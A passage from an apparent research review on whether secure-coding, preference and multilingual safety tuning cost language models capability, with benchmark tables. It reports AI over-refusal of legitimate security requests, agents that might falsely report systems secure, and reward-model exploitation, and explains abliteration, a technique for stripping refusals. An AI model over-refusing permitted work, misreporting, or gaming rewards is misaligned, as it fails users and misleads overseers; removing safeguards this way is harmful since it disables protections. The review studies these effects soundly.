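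SVEN also broke 59% of the programs that had been both working and secure, and SafeCoder broke 28%. Fixing flaws can't explain those losses, because the scanners had found none in these programs. But the scanners miss many flaws. In a hand-checked sample from another model, CodeQL, the scanner most earlier studies relied on, caught only 2 of 21 vulnerable programs.

These were mostly small models that are now old, and later methods have done much better. *PurpCode* (2025) compares three ways of tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the earlier benchmarks with many more tests, and CWEval checks whether code is both correct and secure. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking security requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages:

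| Version | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CWEval | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 79.9 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 90.1 |
| SafeCoder | 48.8 | 59.0 | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| ProSec | 82.3 | 70.9 | 56.0 | 94.3 |
| PurpCode | 82.4 | 66.4 | 52.0 | 97.9 |

SafeCoder lowered the model's HumanEval+ score by 31 points, while ProSec and PurpCode did not lower it. Some of SafeCoder's drop may come from refusals, since the model also refused most harmless requests of other kinds. PurpCode's reinforcement learning included 46,000 ordinary coding problems, nearly a third of its prompts, which probably helped preserve the model's general programming ability.

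Results for reasoning models are more mixed. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) picked 1,327 ordinary coding problems whose solutions could contain a security flaw. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to list the possible flaws in each before writing code, then trained four other models on its reasoning and solutions, leaving that request out of the training data. The four models learned to check for flaws without being asked.

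The share of programs that are both correct and secure is a product:

$$
P(\text{correct and secure})=P(\text{correct})\times P(\text{secure}\mid\text{correct}).
$$

The paper gives the left-hand side and the last factor for CWEval, so dividing one by the other recovers plain correctness. LiveCodeBench contains general programming problems, scored only for correctness. Each cell shows the percentage before and after tuning, and "D" marks models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers:

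| Model | Correct and secure | Secure, if correct | Correct (calculated) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2 → 62.2 | 57.5 → 87.5 | 84 → 71 | 59.4 → 52.6 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9 → 54.1 | 63.4 → 85.2 | 74 → 63 | 53.2 → 55.3 |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6 → 37.1 | 53.7 → 75.4 | 55 → 49 | 52.0 → 45.0 |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8 → 49.2 | 60.9 → 79.8 | 67 → 62 | 53.8 → 55.3 |

All four models produced more code that was both working and secure, but less working code overall. That is an improvement for anyone who would never deploy an insecure program. LiveCodeBench is a better test for an alignment tax because its problems don't ask for security. Two models lost about seven points on it and two gained about two, though each had only one attempt per problem. When the researchers varied the amount of training data, QwQ's score fell from about 60% to 52% within the first 437 examples and then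 levelled off.

Some of the drop in coding scores may come from being asked to write secure code, even without training. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 73.1% to 69.0% on LiveCodeBench when the researchers added that request to the prompt and left its weights unchanged. The source of the training answers also mattered. QwQ lost 6.8 points after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers and 3.6 after training on its own, as the drift account would predict. But it lost only 1.5 after training on Qwen 32B-D's answers, so familiarity can't be the only factor.

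Other methods from 2026 also raise the joint score. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, used task vectors, which are differences between two sets of weights that can be added to a model. This increased the share of programs that were both correct and secure by 2.1 to 36.0 points in six models. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the method in *DeepGuard* (2026) reached 80.8% on a similar joint measure, compared with 70.5% for SVEN, and its plain pass@1 was often close to the untuned model's. Editing weights directly looks less promising. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that it generally damaged correctness more than the rival method CoSec did.

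### When the model could help but won't

Programmers who defend computer systems need to discuss attacks, which makes models more likely to refuse their legitimate requests. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models they tested refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rate for requests to harden a system against attack was 43.8%.

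The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. These were different requests, so the words may not be the whole cause. There is better evidence that claims of authorization trigger refusals, because researchers tested the same tasks with and without them. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission or belonged to the defending team, and 13.7% when the researchers removed those statements. Attackers often make similar claims to trick a model, which may be why honest ones increased refusals.

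The study includes no versions of the three models from before safety tuning, so it can't show how many refusals the tuning caused. The models all date from 2024, but the problem has persisted in a different form. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that Anthropic built Fable 5, released in June 2026, to hand cybersecurity questions to older and weaker models. The security specialist Matt Suiche complained that just asking for secure code could trigger the switch, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described how the safeguards stopped Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after it had found a flaw in the author's own product that needed a one-line fix.

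These are complaints rather than measurements, though in the last case the model clearly had the skill, since it had already found the flaw. Handing a question to another model doesn't change the first model's weights, so it isn't an alignment tax as defined here, even though the customer gets worse code. Anyone testing Fable 5 on secure-coding problems through the ordinary service might unknowingly score the older model on some of them.

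### One attempt or a hundred

Pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises, which matters to programmers who test many candidate solutions. Pass@1 is the model's average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while pass@k with a large $k$ depends on how many problems the model has any reasonable chance of solving.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance on every problem. Tuning raises the chance to 50% on two fifths of the problems and cuts it to 0.1% on the others:

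| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| After tuning | 20% | 41% | 46% |

The tuned model is twice as good as the untuned one for someone who wants a single answer, but less than half as good for someone willing to test a hundred. That drop is a reasonable worry with RLHF because it tends to make a model's answers nearly identical.

The reverse can happen too. If a model would solve a problem 80% of the time but now refuses half its attempts at random, pass@1 falls from 80% to 40%, while pass@10 stays above 99%. Measuring both can therefore help to tell an occasional refusal or formatting slip from a lost skill. In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ that pass, and estimate

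$$
\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.
$$

With two correct answers out of ten, for instance, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

Bai and colleagues looked for a loss of this kind in their 52-billion-parameter model and found none. RLHF improved HumanEval scores at every $k$ they tried, from 1 to 100. At each $k$, they scored each model at the best of ten sampling settings, which included different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and a tuned model may need a higher one to produce varied programs. At a single fixed temperature, it could therefore score lower without having lost any ability. However, the original model with the coding prompt beat the RLHF model at many values of $k$, so better elicitation could again explain the gain.

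### Coding agents

Bai's team, Sivapiran and Uddin, and the secure-coding researchers all tested code that a model wrote in one go. But most professional use of these models now involves agents, which read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. SWE-bench, a common test, gives an agent a real software project and a bug report, then runs the project's tests on its repair. Developers usually publish such scores for finished models, and seldom for the checkpoint just before preference or safety tuning.

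Their results may not carry over to agents. An agent can run its own program, read the error message and correct a wrong character, so a small loss of accuracy might hardly matter. Refusals could matter more, because if each of 20 steps carries an independent 2% chance of refusal, an agent has a 33% chance of at least one. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an agent may simply fail, or even report a system as secure when it isn't.

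A useful experiment would run the checkpoints from before and after preference or safety tuning in the same agent software, with the same tools and time limits. The earlier checkpoint would need to have had SFT, because a base model can rarely follow the tool-call format. Researchers would need to count the failed runs and read them to see whether the agent wrote bad code, refused a step or misformatted a command.

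## Does preference tuning in English help or harm other languages?

Preference data is plentiful in English and scarce in most other languages. A model that people use in Korean or Bengali may therefore have learned what users like from English answers alone. InstructGPT got worse at translating French into English, which suggested that such training could harm a model's ability in other languages, but the model only had to write English in that test.

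Preference tuning in English could disadvantage Korean speakers, for example, in three ways. The model's score on Korean questions might fall from 50% to 45%, which would be an absolute loss and therefore an alignment tax. Or it might rise to 55% while the English score rose from 60% to 80%, so Korean speakers would have a better model than before but be further behind English speakers. Or the model might find the right answer but write it in English. As with a refusal, the model would still have the ability, but a user who can't read English would get no help.

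### Nine models, stage by stage

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine open models with 7 billion parameters each. Two were the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, and four were chat assistants built on them: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling. The other three were the SFT checkpoints of Tülu, Zephyr and Starling, which let the researchers see what each stage of tuning changed.

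They tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Belebele is a multiple-choice reading test with the same questions in every language, and the researchers took the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability as its answer. In TyDiQA, the model had to copy the answer to a question from a paragraph.

On Belebele, tuning significantly improved scores in most languages and never significantly lowered them. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four assistants did worse in Bengali than their base models, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling.

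Ryan and colleagues traced the differences to unintended non-English text in the SFT data. Tülu's developers meant to train it on English, but 13.1% of the messages in its SFT data were in other languages. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Zephyr's SFT data, UltraChat, was 99.9% English, with 876 messages in Spanish, four in Korean and none in Bengali. Even in Tülu's data, only 71 of about 1.3 million messages (0.005%) were in Bengali.

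Yi, a Chinese model, fits this explanation. Its developers used almost entirely Chinese SFT data and did no preference tuning. Its reading scores did not rise significantly in any of the nine languages, and its question answering got worse in a few. But the assistants differed in much more than the languages of their data, and the researchers did not train one model with and without the stray text to isolate its effect.

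The Bengali results are also odd, because Tülu's Belebele score rose in all nine languages, including Bengali. The model got better at choosing answers about Bengali passages and worse at copying answers out of them, so it probably still understood Bengali. Tuning may have changed how it wrote its answers. If it replied in English or put the answer in a long sentence, it would lose points under a scoring method based largely on shared words. The Belebele gains could also be partly superficial, since tuning may have taught the models how multiple-choice questions work.

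SFT changed the scores more than preference tuning did. Zephyr's TyDiQA scores had already dropped in most languages after SFT, so English preference tuning was not the main cause.

### English dialects

The same researchers also compared American, Indian and Nigerian English, using transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without saying certain words. The model read each transcript up to the other player's correct guess, then had to name the secret word.

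Accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between English dialects before tuning and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the increase. In the model that became Starling, SFT raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect, though it significantly raised Zephyr's score for American English.

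These models didn't lose accuracy on any dialect, so the smaller gains on some dialects are not an alignment tax. The gap between dialects was bound to be small before tuning, because the base models named only 5–8% of the words. The pattern didn't hold for every model. Yi gained most on Indian English, by 7.4 points, compared with 4.0 on American English.

The test's ten-token limit on answers caused one apparent loss. The chat version of Qwen, another Chinese model, scored lower than its base model because it started explaining its guesses and reached the limit. When the researchers allowed 100 tokens and used the model's normal chat format, it scored higher than the base model, with the largest gain in American English.

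### A direct test for a multilingual tax

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) isolated preference tuning more cleanly in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They started with Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had been through SFT in 23 languages but had no preference tuning. They tuned some copies with DPO and others with RLOO, a form of on-policy reinforcement learning. In their version of RLOO, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and training favours the one that the reward model scores higher.

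In languages other than English, each preference pair contained one answer that a model wrote directly in the language and one that software translated from English. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so Aya largely learned to avoid text that reads like a translation.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned models' answers with the original Aya's on 200 prompts per language. Its instructions said that a good answer should be in the right language. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each tuned model won minus the percentage it lost:

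| Preference data | DPO, English | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, all 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 18.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 26.5 | 11.2 | 18.0 | 16.4 |

English-only DPO helped English far more than any other language. Its average lead in the other 22 languages was only 2.0 points, which could easily be due to chance. RLOO led by 7.3 points in those languages. When trained on five languages, RLOO led by 19.4 points in the other 18. This gives some support to the idea that on-policy methods such as RLOO generalise better.

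Spanish was the only one of the 23 languages in which the model lost more comparisons than it won after DPO on the largest dataset. It won 39.5% and lost 50.0%, although the data included Spanish. With 200 prompts, one such result among 23 languages could be due to chance.

Dang and colleagues then tested for a multilingual alignment tax and called it minimal. On a version of MMLU in 15 languages, Aya scored 48.2% before preference tuning, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On MGSM, a set of school word problems in seven languages, it scored 36.6% before tuning, 36.1% after DPO and 35.1% after RLOO.

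That description is fair for MMLU, but the mathematics result is less certain because RLOO's average drop amounts to about 26 problems out of 1,750. The Spanish score fell from 45.2% to 38.4%, while the Japanese, French and Chinese scores rose slightly. With 250 problems per language, the sample is too small to show whether tuning harmed Spanish more than the other languages.

These scores also don't show how English-only tuning affects MMLU or mathematics, because the models had trained on preferences in all 23 languages. The scores come from the team's best checkpoints. When the team ran RLOO on the largest dataset, performance dropped sharply after only half a pass through the data. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to exploit the reward model, as Stiennon's summarisation models had, and that this was easier in some languages than in others. The benchmark scores don't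 measure how much capability a model would eventually lose in such a run.

### Carrying English preferences into other languages

In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone SFT on UltraChat, before and after DPO on English preferences only. Average scores over five languages, including English, rose from 52.4% to 53.5% on MMLU, from 42.7% to 46.5% on a set of school science questions, and from 49.7% to 52.3% on HellaSwag. These averages could hide a loss in one of the other four languages, but there was no general decline.

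They then trained the English-tuned model in other languages, using its own scores to rank answers. As the DPO derivation showed, a tuned model contains an implicit reward, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model. To score a Spanish answer, the researchers paired it with the English version of the prompt and an instruction to answer in Spanish, then computed this log-ratio and subtracted a penalty for length. They made the best and worst of ten answers into a new preference pair and trained the model on such pairs in two rounds of DPO.

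This table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length:

| Language | Before DPO | After English DPO | After two multilingual rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0 | 17.2 | 21.2 |
| Spanish | 6.3 | 11.3 | 16.9 |
| Russian | 4.0 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| German | 3.7 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| French | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.1 |

English DPO raised scores in all five languages. English gained 8.2 points and the others gained between 5.0 and 7.1, so English's lead grew in points. But the Russian, German and French scores more than doubled while the English score nearly doubled, so English's lead over those three languages shrank proportionally.

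The multilingual rounds then narrowed the gap by both measures, and the benchmark scores held steady. The implicit reward was imperfect, agreeing with GPT-4o on 71% of English pairs and 61–69% of pairs in the other languages. In a separate run on languages with less training data, the preference rate rose from 3.0% to 7.9% in Bengali and from 10.3% to 23.2% in Thai, but only from 2.6% to 3.2% in Swahili.

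Training on several languages at once can also create conflicts. Suppose that German examples would move two of a model's weights by $g=(2,1)$ and Korean examples by $h=(-1,1)$. Because $g\cdot h=-1$ is negative, the German step partly undoes the Korean one. The conflict disappears if training removes the part of $g$ that opposes $h$:

$$
g'=g-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h=(1.5,\,1.5).
$$

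*CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) combined the corrected steps from ten languages into one direction and kept the half of the preference pairs that best matched it. After five rounds, Llama 3 8B beat its original version in 72.6% of comparisons with this filtering and 66.5% without it.

But training on several languages together can also help. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma 2 2B on one language at a time, its average win rate fell to 38.1%. With the same amount of data spread over ten languages, it reached 59.5%. The ten-language training also raised Gemma's score on a multilingual MMLU from 38.9% to 40.5%. But when the team kept only the preference pairs whose two answers had the most similar rewards, the score fell to 36.4%, so a poor choice of pairs can produce an alignment tax even when the full dataset does not.

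### Answering in the wrong language

A model with language confusion may write its whole answer in the wrong language, switch language for a few lines, or insert a single foreign word. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this, because the model only has to pick a letter. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a benchmark for it in 15 languages. Some prompts are in the language the user wants, and others are in English but ask for an answer in another language, for instance "Reply in French".

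Let $R$ be the set of all answers, $E_L$ those with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with a stray foreign word. The benchmark reports

$$
\text{line pass rate}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|},\qquad
\text{word pass rate}=\frac{|(R\setminus E_L)\setminus E_W|}{|R\setminus E_L|}.
$$

The word pass rate covers only answers that passed the line check, so multiplying it by the line pass rate gives the share of all answers that pass both checks.

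The largest drops were in Meta's Llama models. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the average line pass rate was 94.7% for the base Llama 3 70B and 12.1% for the tuned version. None of the tuned model's answers to the Korean prompts was entirely in Korean, though the model could still have done well on a Korean multiple-choice exam. The base model's answers were not necessarily good, since a base model can stay in the right language without answering the question. Meta largely fixed the problem in Llama 3.1, which had a line pass rate of 99.0% across all 15 languages, up from 46.0% for Llama 3.

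Those comparisons cover every stage of tuning together. To separate the stages, Marchisio and colleagues tuned the base version of Cohere's Command R themselves. The multilingual SFT data was still 90% English, and the multilingual preference data was half English. All figures are percentages:

| Version | Lines, prompt in same language | Lines, prompt in English | Words, prompt in same language | Words, prompt in English |
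|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with five examples in the prompt | 99.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |

Preference tuning lowered the word pass rate in all four comparisons, by 2.1 to 5.3 points. Repeated tests of the same trained model usually differed by a point or two, but the team reports only one training run of each kind. In Russian, the share of answers with neither fault fell from 68% after English SFT to 61% after English preference tuning.

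However, preference tuning made the model better at obeying an English request to reply in another language. English SFT also produced more whole lines in the wrong language than preference tuning did, and adding a small amount of multilingual SFT data almost eliminated this problem. The base model had near-perfect scores when given five examples, which suggests that it could already stay in one language and that English tuning changed its default behavior.

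It is still unclear why preference tuning adds stray words. The researchers found that Command R's Chinese answers tended to switch to English when many next words were about equally likely. Raising the temperature makes such switches more common, and the word pass rate fell from 97.2% at a temperature of zero to 86.5% at 1.0. They hypothesize that preference learning may lower the probability of familiar words and leave more for unusual ones, much like the likelihood displacement that Razin's team observed. But RLHF also tends to make a model's answers more alike, which should make accidental switches rarer.

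### Correcting the language

Preference tuning can also reduce language confusion if the rejected answers are in the wrong language. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on pairs with the preferred answer in Korean and the rejected one in English. They used ORPO, which combines SFT on the preferred answer with a penalty on the rejected one. At a temperature of 1.2, the average share of OLMo2-7B's sentences that were at least 90% Korean rose from 30% to 99%.

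SFT on the Korean answers alone worked almost as well, and DPO did clearly worse. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from training in Korean. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss on a Korean multiple-choice test of general knowledge and vocabulary. They did not test harder reasoning because the models were small.

A stricter rule can reduce accuracy on general tasks. In one experiment, *TLPO* (2026) counts any English in an answer as confusion and compares four ways of training it out. Average accuracy on general tasks fell from 58.2% before training to 56.2% with the paper's own method, 54.6% with either DPO or ORPO, and 50.7% with SFT. SFT also made the confusion worse, and only 47.2% of its answers passed the language check, compared with 77.6% for the paper's method.

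According to *TLPO*, the model relies on English for much of its knowledge and reasoning, so suppressing English disrupts both. The strict rule may also be part of the problem, since a good Korean answer can contain an English abbreviation or product name. A rule that allowed such terms might reduce accuracy less.

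## Does safety tuning across languages cost capability?

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English. A model may therefore refuse to explain how to rob a bank when asked in English but explain it when asked in Latvian. Training the model on refusals in Latvian too is the obvious remedy, but it could make the model's already weak Latvian worse.

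### Removing refusals and putting them back

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had already removed. The removal method, abliteration, relies on the finding that refusal depends largely on one direction inside the network. Developers average the network's activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to a unit vector $v$. They then delete that direction from every activation $h$:

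$$
h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v.
$$

For example, if $v=(1,0)$, an activation of $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$. The original 8B model answered 10% of the study's harmful test requests, and the stripped model answered 59%. For the 70B model, the share rose from 3% to 68%.

The team then trained the stripped models with DPO on pairs in which a refusal was always preferred to a harmful answer. They had 2,889 pairs in each of twelve languages and tried four mixes: all twelve languages, six high-resource ones (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), English alone, and everything except English. The English set was a twelfth the size of the full one, so the mixes differed in size as well as language.

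All four mixes restored most refusals. In the 70B model, the full mix worked best, with 0.5% harmful answers on average, and English alone worked worst, with 5.1% on average and 19.8% in Slovenian. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results for the 8B model, the full mix did worst of the four, with 3.5% harmful answers against 2.5% for English alone, although they write that it was safest at both sizes. Their conclusion that English refusals aren't enough therefore rests on the larger model.

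To look for a cost, they used Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam. The lower-resource languages here are Polish, Czech and Lithuanian, and the models had no new training in Chinese or Korean. All figures are percentages:

| Version | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 8B, Chinese and Korean | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource | 70B, Chinese and Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
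| Original | 57.3 | 47.7 | 50.7 | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Refusals removed | 56.6 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| All twelve languages | 56.3 | 46.2 | 48.1 | 76.2 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Six high-resource | 56.5 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 76.1 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| English only | 56.6 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 76.2 | 68.5 | 69.4 |
| No English | 56.6 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 69.2 |

Compared with the stripped models, tuning on the full mix lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points at 8B and 0.2 at 70B across the eleven tested languages. Tuning on English alone lowered them very little. The largest drop in any one language was 0.74 points, for Lithuanian in the 70B model. English scores hardly changed at either size, so the weaker languages lost slightly more, but few users would notice a difference this small.

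The stripped model is the right baseline for this round of DPO, but Meta had already applied preference and safety tuning to the original Llama models. Abliteration removed the refusals without undoing everything else that tuning had changed, so any capability lost in Meta's tuning was already missing from the baseline. Relearning to refuse may also take smaller changes than learning it from scratch, especially if much of the original refusal mechanism remains.

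The full mix appears to lower scores more when compared with the original models, by 1.4 points at 8B and 0.6 at 70B. Most of that gap existed before the new training began. The 8B comparison is also unsound, because the paper describes its starting point as Llama 3.1 with refusals removed but links to NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, which its developer built from Llama 3 models and tuned further. The difference between the first two rows at 8B therefore can't be attributed to abliteration alone.

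### The right answer in the wrong language

Because Global MMLU can't reveal language confusion, Krasnodębska and colleagues checked which language the models used to answer the harmful requests. They also gave each model short, harmless writing tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had a judge model score the replies from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning how well they did the task.

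Each cell below gives the average for the six high-resource languages, then for six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). The averages were recalculated from the individual language scores because some of the printed averages don't match them.

| Version | 8B, % in right language | 8B, fluency | 8B, correctness | 70B, fluency | 70B, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
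| Original | 100.0 / 99.7 | 3.51 / 2.50 | 3.93 / 2.67 | 4.47 / 3.79 | 4.60 / 4.01 |
| Refusals removed | 97.4 / 84.4 | 4.31 / 2.05 | 3.76 / 2.05 | 4.36 / 4.01 | 4.53 / 4.15 |
| All twelve languages | 66.7 / 70.3 | 4.31 / 2.48 | 3.64 / 1.71 | 4.90 / 4.11 | 4.32 / 3.31 |
| Six high-resource | 92.4 / 69.3 | 4.19 / 2.46 | 3.32 / 1.59 | 4.74 / 4.68 | 3.95 / 3.55 |
| English only | 87.2 / 49.1 | 4.28 / 2.46 | 3.95 / 1.14 | 4.65 / 4.46 | 4.72 / 3.48 |
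| No English | 76.3 / 63.9 | 3.52 / 1.09 | 3.52 / 1.63 | 4.91 / 3.49 | 4.17 / 3.71 |

The 70B model nearly always responded in the right language. The main exception was Italian after training on the full mix, where it did so 86% of the time. The 8B model often switched to another language. After English-only training, it used the right language for only about half of the requests in lower-resource languages.

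More surprisingly, training on refusals in a language didn't reliably keep the model answering in that language. After training on the full mix, which included French, the 8B model answered only 22% of French requests in French, compared with 95% after training on English alone. A copy trained only on German refusals answered 17% of German requests in German, down from 88%.

DPO itself may explain this. Both answers in a German pair are in German, so the loss rewards refusing but not staying in German. If training makes both answers less likely, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin's team described, a refusal in English can become more likely. Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't track the probabilities, so this is only a guess. Released models can also behave this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in any language, but its refusals were almost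 always in English.

On the writing tasks, the clearest loss was in the 70B model. With the full mix, its correctness in the lower-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31, and in Latvian from 4.04 to 2.58, while its average fluency rose slightly. Those losses are much bigger than any on Global MMLU. One possible reason is over-refusal. The training data had no harmless requests and every preferred answer was a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse harmless requests too, in fluent Latvian. The study did not test for over-refusal.

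The 8B writing scores are too unreliable to show how much that model lost. The stripped model's fluency and correctness scores are identical to two decimal places in all six lower-resource languages, which is almost certainly a copying error. The stated number of prompts per language is 50, but many of the averages, such as 4.67, are impossible for 50 whole-number scores, so some versions were probably scored on fewer prompts.

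### Using the model's own English as the teacher

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained with two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher, instead of ready-made refusals. The student receives a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher receives the same request along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Because the model is safer in English, the teacher usually handles the request safely, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

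For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a request $x$, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde w_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,x_{\text{en}},c,y_{<t})\big),
$$

averaged over requests and sampled answers. Here $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, $x_{\text{en}}$ is the English request and $c$ is the instruction. In the on-policy version the student writes $y$, and in the off-policy version the teacher does.

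The weight at each token position is the teacher's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, times one minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's most likely token. The program then rescales the weights to average 1 over the answer. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9, the weight before rescaling is 0.72 when the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, and 0.045 when the student gives it 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on positions where the teacher's confidence is high and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability.

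The team trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and compared the method with SFT and DPO on answers from GPT-4o. They measured knowledge with MMMLU, another translated MMLU, in 15 languages, and reasoning with the MGSM word problems in 11. Each cell gives the MMMLU score, then the MGSM score, in per cent:

| Version | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 58.3 / 63.9 | 64.7 / 64.9 | 48.2 / 56.0 |
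| SFT | 50.6 / 53.0 | 59.2 / 73.4 | 17.7 / 20.8 |
| DPO | 58.0 / 62.9 | 65.2 / 65.4 | 41.5 / 53.1 |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 58.3 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 75.5 | 46.6 / 55.9 |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 58.8 / 63.9 | 66.8 / 74.0 | 48.2 / 58.1 |

On-policy self-distillation didn't lower any of the three models' averages on either test, except for a 0.01-point drop on MMMLU for Llama. It also made them safer than DPO did. On the jailbreak test MultiJail, Llama's failure rate over ten languages fell from 21.2% to 8.4% with DPO and to 2.0% with self-distillation. A fourth model, Llama-2-7B-chat, also kept its scores, but they were so low at the start that this is weak evidence.

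After safety tuning with DPO, Llama-3's MMMLU score fell by 0.9 points in English, 7.9 in Bengali, 17.6 in Yoruba and 19.1 in Swahili. The final scores were 13.0% in Yoruba and 17.4% in Swahili, on a test where guessing gives about 25%. As with the MMLU-Pro scores in Xie's study, results that far below chance suggest refusals or format failures rather than lost ability in the language. The same model's Swahili score on MGSM rose from 30.4% to 34.8%, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of Swahili.

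Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning from on-policy self-distillation is probably a repaired output format. Before tuning, Qwen-3-8B solved 84.4% of the MGSM problems in Spanish but only 51.6% in English. The model is unlikely to have been that much worse at arithmetic in English, and format failures are again a likely cause. English and Chinese accounted for about half of its average gain.

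Self-distillation doesn't always protect capability. When Qin and colleagues showed Llama's teacher a finished refusal instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, the student's MMMLU score collapsed from 48.2% to 18.6%. Qwen-3-8B didn't collapse under the same treatment. Updating the teacher during training could also do harm. At the fastest update rate the team tried, Qwen-3's MMMLU score fell to 58.5% and the model became less safe than before training.

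### When little of the tuning takes hold

A low alignment tax in a language such as Swahili is good news only if the model has also become safer in that language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested the released instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the low-resource group, Qwen refused only 28.8% and Gemma 70.3%. The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in those languages, so they weren't refusing at random.

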